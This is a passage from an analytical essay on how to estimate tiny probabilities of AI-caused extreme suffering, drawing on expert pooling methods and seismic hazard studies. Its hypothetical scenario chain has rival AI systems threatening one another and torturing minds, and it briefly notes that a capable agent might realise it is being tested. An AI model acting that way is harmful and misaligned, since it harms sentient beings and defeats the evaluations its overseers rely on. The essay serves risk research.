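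Modellers can add a "leak" term, an extra probability that covers routes nobody has thought of. If a panel gives one in 100,000 to each of four known routes and one in 10,000 to unknown ones, the total is about one in 7,000, and most of it comes from the leak. Modellers can't work out from any list of routes how large the leak should be, and the leak doesn't cover the possibility that the whole model is wrong. But leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero, which is surely too low. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, omit it for simplicity but acknowledge that it is important. Participants in the 2026 workshop likewise suggested that many current methods may in effect give only lower bounds.

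### Splitting branches and adding steps

The more finely an analyst divides a list of causes, the higher the total probability tends to be. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that when they split one branch of the car tree in two, people attributed more failures to the two halves combined than others had attributed to the whole branch. For extreme suffering, the effect could be large because people don't like to write very small numbers. An expert who never writes a probability below one in 1,000 will give that figure to "a malicious group uses AI to torture minds". If the form instead lists ten kinds of malicious group, the expert's total will be about 1%.

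The Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues may have had this problem. Its experts gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be at least 85%. The implied chance is lower because the risks aren't independent and a single disaster could count under several headings. Still, it would have been worth asking the same experts for the chance of at least one catastrophe.

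Adding steps to a single path has the opposite effect. Suppose an expert gives 30% to step 4, that the threatening system carries out its threat, and an analyst then splits it into three steps: the system is still able to act, nobody stops it, and it still thinks the threat is worth carrying out. The expert's answers for these would have to average about 67% to be consistent with the original 30%. If the expert is unsure and says 50% for each, step 4 falls to 12.5%. If the same happens to all five steps, the chain's probability falls from about one in 400 (five steps at 30%) to about one in 33,000 (15 steps at 50%), even though it describes the same path.

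Long chains also tend to include unnecessary steps. The conflict chain includes a threat, but an AI system might torture minds out of revenge without threatening anybody first. It also includes a failure of bargaining, but a system might carry out a threat even after getting its way, to frighten others. Each unnecessary step excludes some ways the outcome could happen. Murray and colleagues avoid steps that an attacker could do without. They also warn that experts can often estimate a broad step well because they implicitly allow for many ways it could happen, and that dividing the step forces them to choose particular ways and forget the rest.

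The "unlikelihood effect" described earlier also lowers estimates, so it is hard to predict whether a detailed tree might push an estimate up or down. A sensible precaution is to ask for the probability of the outcome both as a whole and in steps, and to draw the tree in at least two ways. If the answers differ a hundredfold, the panel should review the steps to find out why before it publishes any of the estimates.

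### How AI researchers use these methods

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, published a six-step method in December 2025. They choose scenarios, divide each one into quantities that experts can estimate, and estimate the risk without AI. Then they pick measures of AI ability, usually benchmark scores, ask experts how much each quantity would change with AI at each level of ability, and combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

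For cyberattacks, expected annual damage is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. If, hypothetically, 50 groups make four attempts each, with a 5% success rate and $2 million of damage per success, the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI doubles both the attempts and the success rate, it rises to $80 million. The success rate is the product of the chances of completing each step of an attack, such as getting into a network and then installing malicious software.

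The simulation takes all the values in each run from a single expert, so one expert's pessimism carries over from step to step. For example, if one expert gives 10% to each of five steps and another gives 30%, the average of their two products is about 0.12%. If the simulation instead picked an expert at random for each step, the average would be about 0.03%.

As a test, SaferAI secretly altered three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before a cybersecurity expert reviewed the set. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, but this was only one person, in a field with a long record of real attacks. A reviewer of the conflict chain would have no such record to compare the numbers with.

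Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues' *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) borrows more directly from the nuclear industry. Analysts work systematically through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and trace how each could lead to harm. They then place each risk in a broad probability band rather than giving an exact figure. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the formula multiplies only three factors: the chance that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. With so few factors, the result shrinks less than it would in a long chain of multiplied probabilities. But an AI system that carries out its own threat isn't being misused, so the second factor would need rewording for the conflict route.

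Bayesian networks handle common causes better than a simple chain. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. In the spite example, arrows would run from spite to steps 2, 3 and 4. The panel would need nine probabilities instead of five: one for spite, two for each of the three steps it affects, and one for each of the other two. The tables grow quickly, since an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they are poorly suited to an arms race, in which each side's actions keep changing the other's. SaferAI also uses a network, but leaves out many possible connections, such as the effect of easier success on how many attackers try.

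Jackson and colleagues list many problems that the workshop left open. Nobody agrees on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk. Most models describe a single point in time, though attackers and defenders adapt to each other. Extra detail can make a model look more accurate while making its results depend more on guesses. As with extreme suffering, there are no past outcomes to test predictions against. The participants expected the field to need several models of each risk, partly because differences between the models' results would show which assumptions matter.

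European rules give companies a reason to solve these problems. Companies that develop the most advanced models and sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must both model and estimate systemic risks, using "state of the art" methods that the code doesn't define. The code lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

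Extreme suffering isn't on the list, and none of these models covers it. The workshop dealt with misuse of AI for cyberattacks and weapons, and with some kinds of loss of control. SaferAI has tested its method in depth only on cyberattacks, and recommends modelling very rare, very severe outcomes separately because its method probably underestimates them. The usual units of harm are another obstacle. California's law on advanced AI, for instance, defines a catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and the distress of a trillion AI systems might not count towards either figure.

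### What evidence could inform

The conflict chain could still help a panel decide where to look for evidence.

| Step | Evidence that could inform it | What would remain judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rival AI systems with vast computing power | Growth in computing power; the gap between leading developers | Whether AI systems would control it, and with what goals |
| 2. A threat | Experiments in which AI agents bargain | Whether far more capable systems would behave alike |
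| 3. Bargaining fails | The same experiments; the history of human wars | How well AI systems could make binding agreements |
| 4. The threat is carried out | Very little | Nearly all of it |
| 5. At least 100 trillion years of distress | The computing power needed to run each mind | Whether anyone could stop it |

Evidence could help most with step 1. Growiec and Prettner, for example, argue that a single AI system may eventually dominate its rivals, because software costs nothing to copy and a lead in intelligence would compound. If so, two systems powerful enough for such a conflict may never exist at the same time, or may do so only briefly. Researchers could track whether the gap between the leading developers is widening.

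Experiments would help with steps 2 and 3 but very little with step 4. A researcher can test whether an AI agent makes threats in a game, but can't test whether it would torture a trillion minds by letting it do so. A capable agent might also realise that it is being tested. The minds at step 5 must also be able to suffer, which is a separate condition.

Suppose that good evidence settled steps 1 to 3 at 30%, 10% and 10%, while defensible estimates for steps 4 and 5 still ranged from 1% to 50% each. The probability of the whole chain could be from about one in 3 million to one in 1,300. Evidence that one step is very unlikely would help much more, because a chain can't be more probable than its least probable step. If researchers could show that step 1 had at most a one in 100,000 chance, the panel could put the same limit on this route to extreme suffering without agreeing about step 4.

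## Combining experts' probabilities

Experts who have worked through the same steps and heard each other's arguments may still give probabilities that differ by a factor of a thousand, and someone then has to decide what to report. When the probabilities are very small, two standard methods of combining the same answers can give results that differ by a factor of 35. The method hardly matters for more ordinary questions. If three people put the chance of rain at 20%, 30% and 40%, for example, the mean and the median are both 30%.

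### Four rules

Suppose n experts give the probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The linear pool is a weighted average,

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where the weights add up to 1. With equal weights it is the ordinary mean. The geometric mean multiplies the probabilities and takes the nth root:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

In effect, it averages the exponents, so the geometric mean of 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ is 10⁻³. Forecasters often apply it to odds instead. The odds of an event are o = p / (1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, or one to four. The pooled odds are

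O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n),

and the pooled probability is O / (1 + O). The median is the middle answer when the analyst sorts them, or the mean of the middle two if n is even.

Now take five invented answers to a question about extreme suffering: 10⁻², 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷.

| Rule | All five | Without the highest | Without the lowest | Lowest changed to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻³ | 2.2 × 10⁻³ |
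| Median | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Geometric mean | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 |

The expert who answered 10⁻² supplies 90% of the arithmetic mean. Without that expert, the mean falls eightfold, while the lowest expert could give any answer from zero to one in a million and barely change it. The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, because a single zero makes the result zero. Replacing the zero with one in a trillion gives 6.3 × 10⁻⁶, but one in a quadrillion would give 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and nobody can say which the expert meant.

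Three members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, estimated the chance that an alien invasion will kill more than a million people in some year of the next ten. They answered 0.1%, 0.0001% and 0.00000025%, and the group reported the geometric mean, 0.00014%. The ordinary mean would have been about 0.033%, nearly 250 times higher. On another question, whether someone will shut down the simulation we might be living in, one forecaster wrote: "Unfalsifiable! I will add more zeros. What are you gonna do about it?" With a geometric mean, one forecaster can greatly lower the group's answer by adding zeros. If there are four forecasters, every three zeros that one of them adds divide the group's answer by 5.6.

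For the five invented answers, the geometric means of probabilities and of odds agree to two digits, because odds and probabilities are nearly equal when both are small. They differ when an expert gives a large probability. If two experts answer 1% and 99%, the geometric mean of the probabilities is 10% for the event happening and also 10% for it not happening, although the two should add up to 100%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 50% for each. A panel that wants a geometric mean should therefore use odds, especially for the separate steps of an event tree, where answers of 50% or 90% are common.

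The right rule depends on why the experts disagree. If exactly one of them has the correct model of the world, and each is equally likely to be that one, then the probability of the event is the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, just as the chance of drawing a red ball from a randomly chosen urn is the average over the urns. If instead all five are estimating the same quantity and each is off by some factor, an estimate that is ten times too high and one that is ten times too low cancel out in a geometric mean, but not in an arithmetic mean.

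No rule for combining probabilities has every property an analyst would want. Suppose two experts consider two routes to extreme suffering that can't both happen. One gives 10⁻² to the first route and 10⁻⁴ to the second, and the other gives the reverse, so they agree that the total is about 1%. If the analyst takes the geometric mean for each route and adds the results, the total drops to 0.2%. An ordinary mean keeps the total at about 1%, but its result depends on whether the analyst averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose all five experts agree that a discovery multiplies the odds of extreme suffering by 1,000. The result is 30% if each expert updates and the analyst then takes the mean, but 69% if the analyst takes the mean first and then updates it. The order makes no difference with the geometric mean of odds.

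### Expert 5

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran into the weakness of the mean in its 1980s earthquake study. Five ground-motion experts chose models of how shaking weakens with distance. One of them, identified only as Expert 5, chose a model that implied a much higher hazard than the others' models.

DOE's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992) advised the Department of Energy's own sites on what to do with the Livermore study and its rival from EPRI. By Livermore's own account, as DOE summarised it, the results were "extremely sensitive" to Expert 5, above all at sites on rock. At the typical nuclear site, Livermore's median hazard was 1.67 times EPRI's with Expert 5 included and 1.06 times without, according to DOE's comparison at a peak acceleration of 0.20 g. So even the median, which is supposed to resist outliers, moved noticeably when one expert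 in five left. (A median resists a change in how extreme an answer is. It does not resist a change in how many answers lie on each side.)

Expert 5 also widened the spread. DOE measured this by dividing the 85th percentile of the hazard, the value that 85% of the weighted results fall below, by the median. The ratio was about 3.5 in the EPRI study, 7.2 in Livermore's without Expert 5 and 11.2 with him. A wider spread raises the mean even if the median stays put. Livermore found that its hazard estimates roughly followed a lognormal distribution, one whose logarithms form a bell curve. For such a distribution,

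mean = median × e^(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. A ratio of 7.2 corresponds to a σ of about 1.9 and a mean six times the median. A ratio of 11.2 corresponds to a σ of about 2.3 and a mean 15 times the median, which lies at about the 88th percentile. That fits what DOE reported, namely that Livermore's mean curves generally lay above the 85th percentile.

Even without Expert 5, Livermore's spread was twice EPRI's. When Livermore later questioned its experts again about the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, the mean hazard at 0.20 g fell by a factor of about eight. Expert 5 had changed his model by then, but DOE judged that this mattered little at Savannah River, which sits on deep soil. The other experts had also changed their answers. Those who estimated how often earthquakes occur had mostly narrowed their ranges, and those who estimated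 ground motion had dealt explicitly with random variation.

A National Research Council panel, which reviewed the 1997 rules for expert panels, reports that Livermore's researchers concluded the two studies differed because of how they had questioned their experts. Once they allowed for this, the gap between the means shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors. A different pooling rule would have hidden the disagreement, and no one would have learned that the questioning had caused it.

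The Department of Energy needed an answer before then. Its working group left Expert 5 out of one draft of the standard and put him back in the next. According to DOE, a reviewer objected that including him raised the recommended acceleration by 25 to 40 percent, and the final version left him out again. The group used the median curves from both studies and multiplied the result by a standard factor, 1.65 or 1.80, to approximate the mean, because it didn't trust anyone to calculate the mean directly.

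### The mean or a percentile

Engineers have argued ever since about which curve a regulator should use. The NRC based its guidance for new reactors on the median in 1997 and switched to the mean in 2007. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) gives the mean and the 84th percentile as examples of what designers use for critical sites today.

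Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro defended the mean in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* (2005). The best argument for it is that it is the only one of these numbers that gives the expected amount of harm. Suppose a country has 100 reactors. Its seismologists give 90% of the weight to a model in which dangerous shaking hits each site once in a million years, and 10% to a model in which it happens once in a thousand. The median rate is once in a million years, whatever rate the second model gives, so a regulator who relies on it will expect such shaking somewhere in the country about once in 10,000 years. The mean rate is about once in 10,000 years at each site, or about once a century somewhere in the country.

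Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer had argued against using the mean earlier that year, in *Probability and Uncertainty in Seismic Hazard Analysis*. They doubted that the weights on a logic tree are precise enough to average with. In the example, cutting the pessimistic model's weight from 10% to 1% divides the mean by nine without changing the median, and no seismologist can say whether such a model deserves 1% or 10%. They preferred to have the regulator choose a percentile based on how confident society wants to be that the true hazard is lower. Livermore had called its own mean a relatively poor basis for comparing sites, and Savy, who worked on its study, recommended the median for design at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory.

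Percentiles can be unstable too. Raising the weight on the pessimistic model from 10% to 16% moves the 85th percentile from one in a million to one in a thousand. A percentile also doesn't reflect how high the probabilities above it are.

For extreme suffering, the argument for the mean is sound even though there is only one future. Someone who can't tell which of the five invented experts is right should put the probability at 2.2 × 10⁻³, and would lose money on average by betting at the odds the median implies. But this holds only if they believe the expert who said 10⁻² meant it. Many people write 1% when they mean "very unlikely", as the public's answers about extinction showed. If the highest answer comes from an anonymous survey, the median is safer, because a single misuse of the scale can't dominate it. The case for the mean is much stronger when an expert has defended the highest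 answer for days against well-informed critics.

### Cooke's classical model

Both arguments would matter less if analysts knew which experts to trust. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed a way to find out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). His classical model weights experts by how well they answer seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.

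For each seed question, the expert gives three values: one that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four bins. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find 5% of the true answers in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. If the shares that actually fall in the bins are s₁ to s₄, the analyst calculates the mismatch

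I = s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05),

which is zero for a perfect match. The calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. To find it, the analyst compares 2N × I, where N is the number of seed questions, with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving enormously wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score, K. The analyst takes a background range that covers all the experts' answers to a question and works out what share of it, r₁ to r₄, each of the expert's bins occupies. The score for that question is

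0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄),

and K is the average over all the questions. It rises as the expert's ranges get narrower. The weight is then proportional to

C × K if C is at least α, and zero otherwise.

The analyst can fix the cut-off α at, say, 0.05, or choose the value that gives the combined answer the best score. The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' probabilities (a linear pool).

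Three hypothetical experts each answer 20 seed questions. Expert A's 90% ranges cover 30% of the background range, B's cover 20%, and C's cover 4%.

| Expert | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 53% |
| B | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.15 | 47% |
| C | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.58 | 0% |

Expert C sounds the most precise, but eight of the 20 true answers fell outside C's ranges, when only two should have. The cut-off removes C. Even without the cut-off, C would get a weight of only 1%, because calibration scores can differ by factors of hundreds, while information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of three or four.

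Analysts seldom learn the answers to the questions they care about, so they test the method by setting some seed questions aside, calculating weights from the rest and scoring the combined answer on the ones they set aside. The decision analyst Robert Clemen did this in 2008 for 14 past studies, leaving out one question at a time. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of them, but chance alone would produce nine or more wins about one time in five. Cooke objected that the test was unfair. Leaving out a question raises the weight of whoever got it badly wrong, and the test then scores the combined answer on that same question.

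Abigail Colson and Cooke tried a different split in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). In 33 studies, they used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the other 20% to test them. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the studies, which would be unlikely by chance. They did better because their combined answers were about twice as informative, but their calibration was only about three-quarters as good. Giving up calibration for informativeness is a poor trade for a panel on extreme suffering, because a range that is too narrow is more dangerous for its readers than one that is too wide.

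Luck also affects the weights more than their apparent precision implies. The calibration score is a p-value, and for a perfectly calibrated expert a p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Two such experts could easily score 0.9 and 0.1, and one would then get nine times the weight of the other by chance. The method is much better at detecting experts like C than at ranking experts like A and B. In practice, one or two experts often get nearly all the weight, which is awkward to explain to the rest of the panel.

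Critics also ask whether seed questions resemble the real ones closely enough. Livermore, for example, could have asked its experts about shaking recorded in moderate eastern earthquakes. Expert 5 might have done poorly on these questions and lost his influence, or he might have done well and his model might still have been wrong about the large earthquakes that nobody had recorded.

### Testing track records on AI

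The 2022 extinction tournament is a rare chance to see whether performance weights could help with forecasts about AI. Of its 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. Those 38 covered AI progress, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the forecasts with what happened.

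Experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and the best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Members of the public scored far worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But the typical participant was no more accurate than two crude formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favored the formulas.

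Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

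The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views on every long-run risk it examined. If accurate and inaccurate forecasters hold much the same range of views about extinction, giving more weight to the accurate ones will not move the estimate in any particular direction, but it will make the estimate noisier because fewer people will determine it. In the five-answer example, a scheme that gave nearly all the weight to whoever scored best on unrelated questions could produce anything from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷.

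Skill may still matter for long-run forecasts despite the lack of correlation, because thirty-eight questions, many of them easy for a formula, can't separate good forecasters from lucky ones very well. Judging people only on the four AI questions, where the experts did better, wouldn't solve this, because all four outcomes were surprises in the same direction. Someone who always predicts rapid progress would have scored well on every one, so they amount to little more than a single test. Expecting rapid progress also doesn't commit anyone to a view about suffering. A researcher could have foreseen the Olympiad result and still think that no AI will ever feel pain or have a reason to inflict it.

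Calibration is also harder to test for tiny probabilities. Twenty seed questions can show whether an expert is surprised one time in 20 or eight times in 20, but testing forecasts of one in a million would take millions of questions. For some of the experts a panel would need, there are no seed questions at all. A philosopher of mind, for example, can't be scored on judgments about which machines are conscious, because no answers will be available to check them against.

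Performance weights would make more sense for parts of the problem. In the chain of steps from rival AI systems to extreme suffering, the first step depends on how fast computing power grows and how far ahead the leading developer is. Experts could forecast both a year in advance and then check their forecasts. A panel could weight its machine-learning researchers by how accurate their forecasts were on such questions, and use those weights only for that step.

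### Equal weights, and who counts as an expert

Where track records don't help, most panels give every expert the same weight. In a comment to the NRC, the Association of Engineering Geologists complained that both of the 1980s studies had treated each expert's opinion as equally accurate. Budnitz and colleagues partly agreed. With equal weights, an analyst doesn't have to say who the best expert is, a judgement that is hard to defend to a regulator. But equal weights are justified only if the experts are equally credible and either fully independent, which is virtually impossible, or equally dependent on each other. If four of five panellists learned about s-risks from the same paper and the fifth did not, equal weights in effect give that paper 80% of the total weight.

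The committee wanted to create these conditions by having all the experts study the same data and question each other. In its trial workshops, experts who disagreed about which ground-motion model was best still gave very similar weights to the models in the full set. Weighting the experts equally matters much less once their judgments are this similar.

Some outliers will remain. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) describes a seismologist who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the scale would strike throughout a whole region of the United States. The panel is meant to represent a larger community, so if only one in a hundred seismologists believes this, his weight should be one in a hundred, rather than the one in five he would get as one of five equally weighted panellists. In the five-answer example, reducing the weight of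 the highest answer to 1% and sharing the rest equally among the other four lowers the mean from 2.2 × 10⁻³ to 3.7 × 10⁻⁴.

This method depends on knowing who belongs to the community. The view of an expert who gives a 1% chance of extreme suffering might be shared by one in a hundred machine-learning researchers but half of the people who have studied s-risks. The committee also required that an outlier be unable to support their view with solid data or reasoning. Nobody has solid data on extreme suffering, including the expert who answered one in ten million. That low answer is further from the median than the high one, but an analyst who uses the mean has little reason to challenge it, because removing it would hardly change the result. A panel should require equally good arguments for low and high answers.

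### Publishing the whole spread

Seismologists usually publish the mean, median and several percentile hazard curves together, and Aldama-Bustos and Douglas want every study to report its total uncertainty as well. A small panel can print each expert's answer and reasons without names, as Samotsvety did for its question about alien invasion. For the five invented experts, the summary would include the range of answers (one in 100 to one in ten million), the mean (one in 450), the median (one in 10,000), and the fact that a single expert accounted for 90% of the mean.

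Reporting several figures has drawbacks. Campaigners will quote the highest and sceptics the lowest, and someone dividing a budget still needs one number. The panel should therefore name its preferred rule for combining the experts' answers before it sees them. Otherwise it can choose between one in 450 and one in 16,000 (the geometric mean) according to which sounds more sensible, and the result will mostly reflect the panel's own prior opinion.

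There is some evidence that pooling helps. In the extinction tournament, the median forecast on the resolved questions was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, though it didn't beat the formula that extended current trends. People's errors on those questions could cancel out, but errors about whether software can suffer may not if the same argument has persuaded most of the panel.

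Experts' reasons are often more useful than their pooled probability. Suppose two experts agree that the chance of extreme suffering is 1% if software can suffer and one in ten million if it can't, but one is certain that it can and the other is certain that it can't. Their answers differ by a factor of 100,000, and the mean, about 0.5%, describes neither view. A reader who sees only the answers can't tell that the experts disagree about only one thing. Budnitz and colleagues allowed for such cases by letting the person who combines the answers weigh the disputed evidence directly, instead of assigning each expert a fixed weight.

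A panel can also use the spread to decide how to spend its remaining time. If one answer supplies 90% of the mean, the argument behind it deserves more scrutiny than the other four together. If that argument fails and the expert withdraws the answer, the mean falls to an eighth of its value. If it holds up, the experts who answered one in 100,000 and one in ten million need to explain why their answers are so much lower.

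## Probabilities beyond the range of the data

In the 1998 earthquake study for Yucca Mountain, the judgments of one of the seven experts accounted for about half of the estimated hazard from ground acceleration at 10⁻⁶ a year. Neither he nor his colleagues knew this, because nobody had shown them results for probabilities that small. The study was the most complex of its kind at the time, and the first to follow the SSHAC process at Level 4. Its results at very low probabilities were so implausible that the Department of Energy paid for a five-year, $5 million research programme on them.

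### From 0.7 g to 11 g

Six teams of three experts judged where and how often earthquakes would occur, and seven individual experts judged how hard they would shake Yucca Mountain. The experts met in workshops between April 1995 and June 1997. For the repository's design, they aimed to estimate the levels of shaking that would be exceeded with probabilities of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴ a year (Stepp, Wong and colleagues, 2001, *Probabilistic seismic hazard analyses for ground motions and fault displacement*). At 10⁻⁴, the peak acceleration on bare rock was about 0.7 g (Stamatakos, 2017, *Yucca Mountain Seismic Hazard Analysis*), which nobody found surprising.

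But the rules on burying nuclear waste required the Department of Energy to consider events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁸ a year, so analysts later extended the same curves.

| Yearly probability | Peak acceleration | Peak velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 g | 3 m/s |
| 10⁻⁷ | 6 g | 6.5 m/s |
| 10⁻⁸ | 11 g | 13 m/s |

The highest ground velocity that any instrument had recorded was about 3 m/s, in the magnitude 7.6 earthquake in Taiwan in 1999. The fault slipped 9 metres near the instrument, about five times as far as the faults near Yucca Mountain slip. Engineers then had to scale up real earthquake records to match the curves, and some of the scaled records for 10⁻⁷ reached 20 g. Hanks and colleagues wrote in their 2006 workshop report that at least some qualified seismologists considered such shaking "physically unrealizable", and by 2013 they had changed "at least some" to "most".

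Some people on the project argued that the figures did no harm as long as the repository passed its safety test with them. Leon Reiter, of the federal board that reviewed the project's technical work, disagreed, arguing that an exaggerated hazard could distort engineers' understanding of how the repository would behave, add unreasonable costs and make scientists lose confidence in the whole analysis.

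### How doubt became acceleration

For each kind of earthquake, the ground-motion experts gave a median level of shaking, the random spread around it, and their uncertainty about both numbers. They assumed that the spread was lognormal, so shaking that lies z standard deviations above the median equals

median × e^(zσ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. A lognormal distribution has no upper limit. For any acceleration, however absurd, it gives some probability of exceeding it.

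Suppose a fault produces a large earthquake once every 50,000 years on average, with a median acceleration of 0.5 g at the site and a σ of 0.6. The shaking that has a yearly probability of 10⁻⁸ of being exceeded is then the level that one in 2,000 of these earthquakes would exceed. Suppose the expert is also unsure of the median, and describes that uncertainty with another lognormal distribution with a σ of 0.7. The analyst averages over both distributions by adding the squares of the two σs and taking the square root, which gives a combined σ of about 0.92.

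| Yearly probability | Share of earthquakes | Random spread only | With doubt about the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 20 | 1.3 g | 2.3 g |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 200 | 2.3 g | 5.4 g |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 2,000 | 3.6 g | 10.4 g |

These invented inputs give results close to the real study's, even though they look unremarkable. Uncertainty about the median raises the figure at 10⁻⁶ by about 70% and nearly triples the figure at 10⁻⁸.

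The organisers had asked the experts to estimate the shaking that specific earthquakes would cause, hoping they would think about the shaking itself. Instead, the experts mostly thought about how much weight to give each published model. None considered an upper limit on the shaking, since it would hardly have mattered at a probability of 10⁻⁴.

John Anderson, the expert who supplied half of the acceleration hazard at 10⁻⁶, had widened his uncertainty about nearby earthquakes late in the project, both because all the models might be wrong and because they predicted stronger shaking than was compatible with some precariously balanced rocks near the site. The rocks were a reason to extend his range only downwards, but he extended it in both directions. All seven experts used symmetric distributions, although they were free not to. As a result, his doubt that the shaking could be as strong as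 predicted helped to raise the estimate. Still, leaving him out would have lowered the mean hazard at 10⁻⁶ by only about 40%, far too little to explain 11 g.

### Why a simple cut-off would not have worked

Gabriel Toro concluded at the 2004 workshop that the obvious remedy, cutting off the random spread at, say, three standard deviations, would have had no significant effect at 10⁻⁸. The toy example shows why. Shaking there typically reaches 10.4 g when the median is nearly 3 g instead of 0.5 g and the shaking is only about two standard deviations above that median. A cut at three standard deviations lowers the 10⁻⁸ acceleration by only about 5%, because it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the median.

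A cut-off can matter a lot in other cases. *The Need for Upper Bounds on Seismic Ground Motion* (Strasser, Bommer and Abrahamson, 2004) shows hazard curves for a hypothetical site where the choice of a cut-off at three, four, five or six standard deviations largely determines the result at 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸. The example uses a single ground-motion model, so disagreement between models could not replace the tail that the cut-off removed.

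There was also little evidence for any particular cut-off. In sets of about 1,000 recordings, the strongest shaking was three or more standard deviations above the median, about what a lognormal distribution predicts. One published proposal set the limit at two standard deviations because anything stronger was "unlikely". As Strasser and colleagues point out, unlikely shaking is still possible, and about one earthquake in 44 should exceed that limit. Stamatakos and two co-authors found in 2010 that very strong shaking was rarer than a lognormal distribution predicts, but their data came from the aftershocks of one earthquake. In 2013, Hanks and colleagues still knew of no analysis that justified a cut-off at any number of standard deviations.

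Seismologists had tried to set limits before, but a later earthquake can exceed any limit based on the strongest shaking recorded so far. George Housner, influenced by a 1940 recording from California, proposed that peak acceleration would never exceed 0.5 g. As instruments recorded stronger shaking, other researchers suggested limits of 0.75 g, then 1 g or 1.5 g. By 2003, twelve earthquakes had produced more than 1 g somewhere.

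### What rock can carry

The strength of the ground provides a better limit. Seismologists usually treat rock as elastic, meaning it springs back however hard it is shaken. Real rock cracks and crushes, which uses up energy that would otherwise reach the surface.

The seismologist Joe Andrews modelled roughly the worst earthquake the nearest large fault could produce. He assumed that friction on the fault collapsed almost completely, which made the fault slip 15 metres at the surface, more than twice as far as in any known earthquake of this type. From this model, Hanks and colleagues put the limit on ground velocity at 5.8 m/s if the rock stays elastic and 3.6 m/s if it yields. Even the higher figure is less than half of the 13 m/s in the extended study. A group of about 20 scientists simulated simplified versions of the earthquake with several independently written programs, and the results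 agreed well.

The volcanic rock inside Yucca Mountain provided another constraint. It is full of cavities left by gas bubbles 12.8 million years ago, and strong enough shaking would have cracked the rock between them. *Bounding Peak Ground Velocities for Seismic Events at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (King, Coppersmith and Quittmeyer, 2004) calculated that this damage would begin at a peak ground velocity between 1.5 and 4.5 m/s. Geologists found no such damage, and the paper proposed this range as a reasonable upper bound.

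But the undamaged rock can't rule out shaking that is rare enough not to have happened yet. Suppose that shaking of 3 m/s would crack the rock. If such shaking had a yearly probability of 10⁻⁶, it should have occurred about 13 times in 12.8 million years, and the chance of it never occurring would be about one in 360,000. If its yearly probability were 10⁻⁸, that chance would be 88%. The rock is therefore excellent evidence against the 1998 result at 10⁻⁶, but it can't show that a 10⁻⁸ event is impossible.

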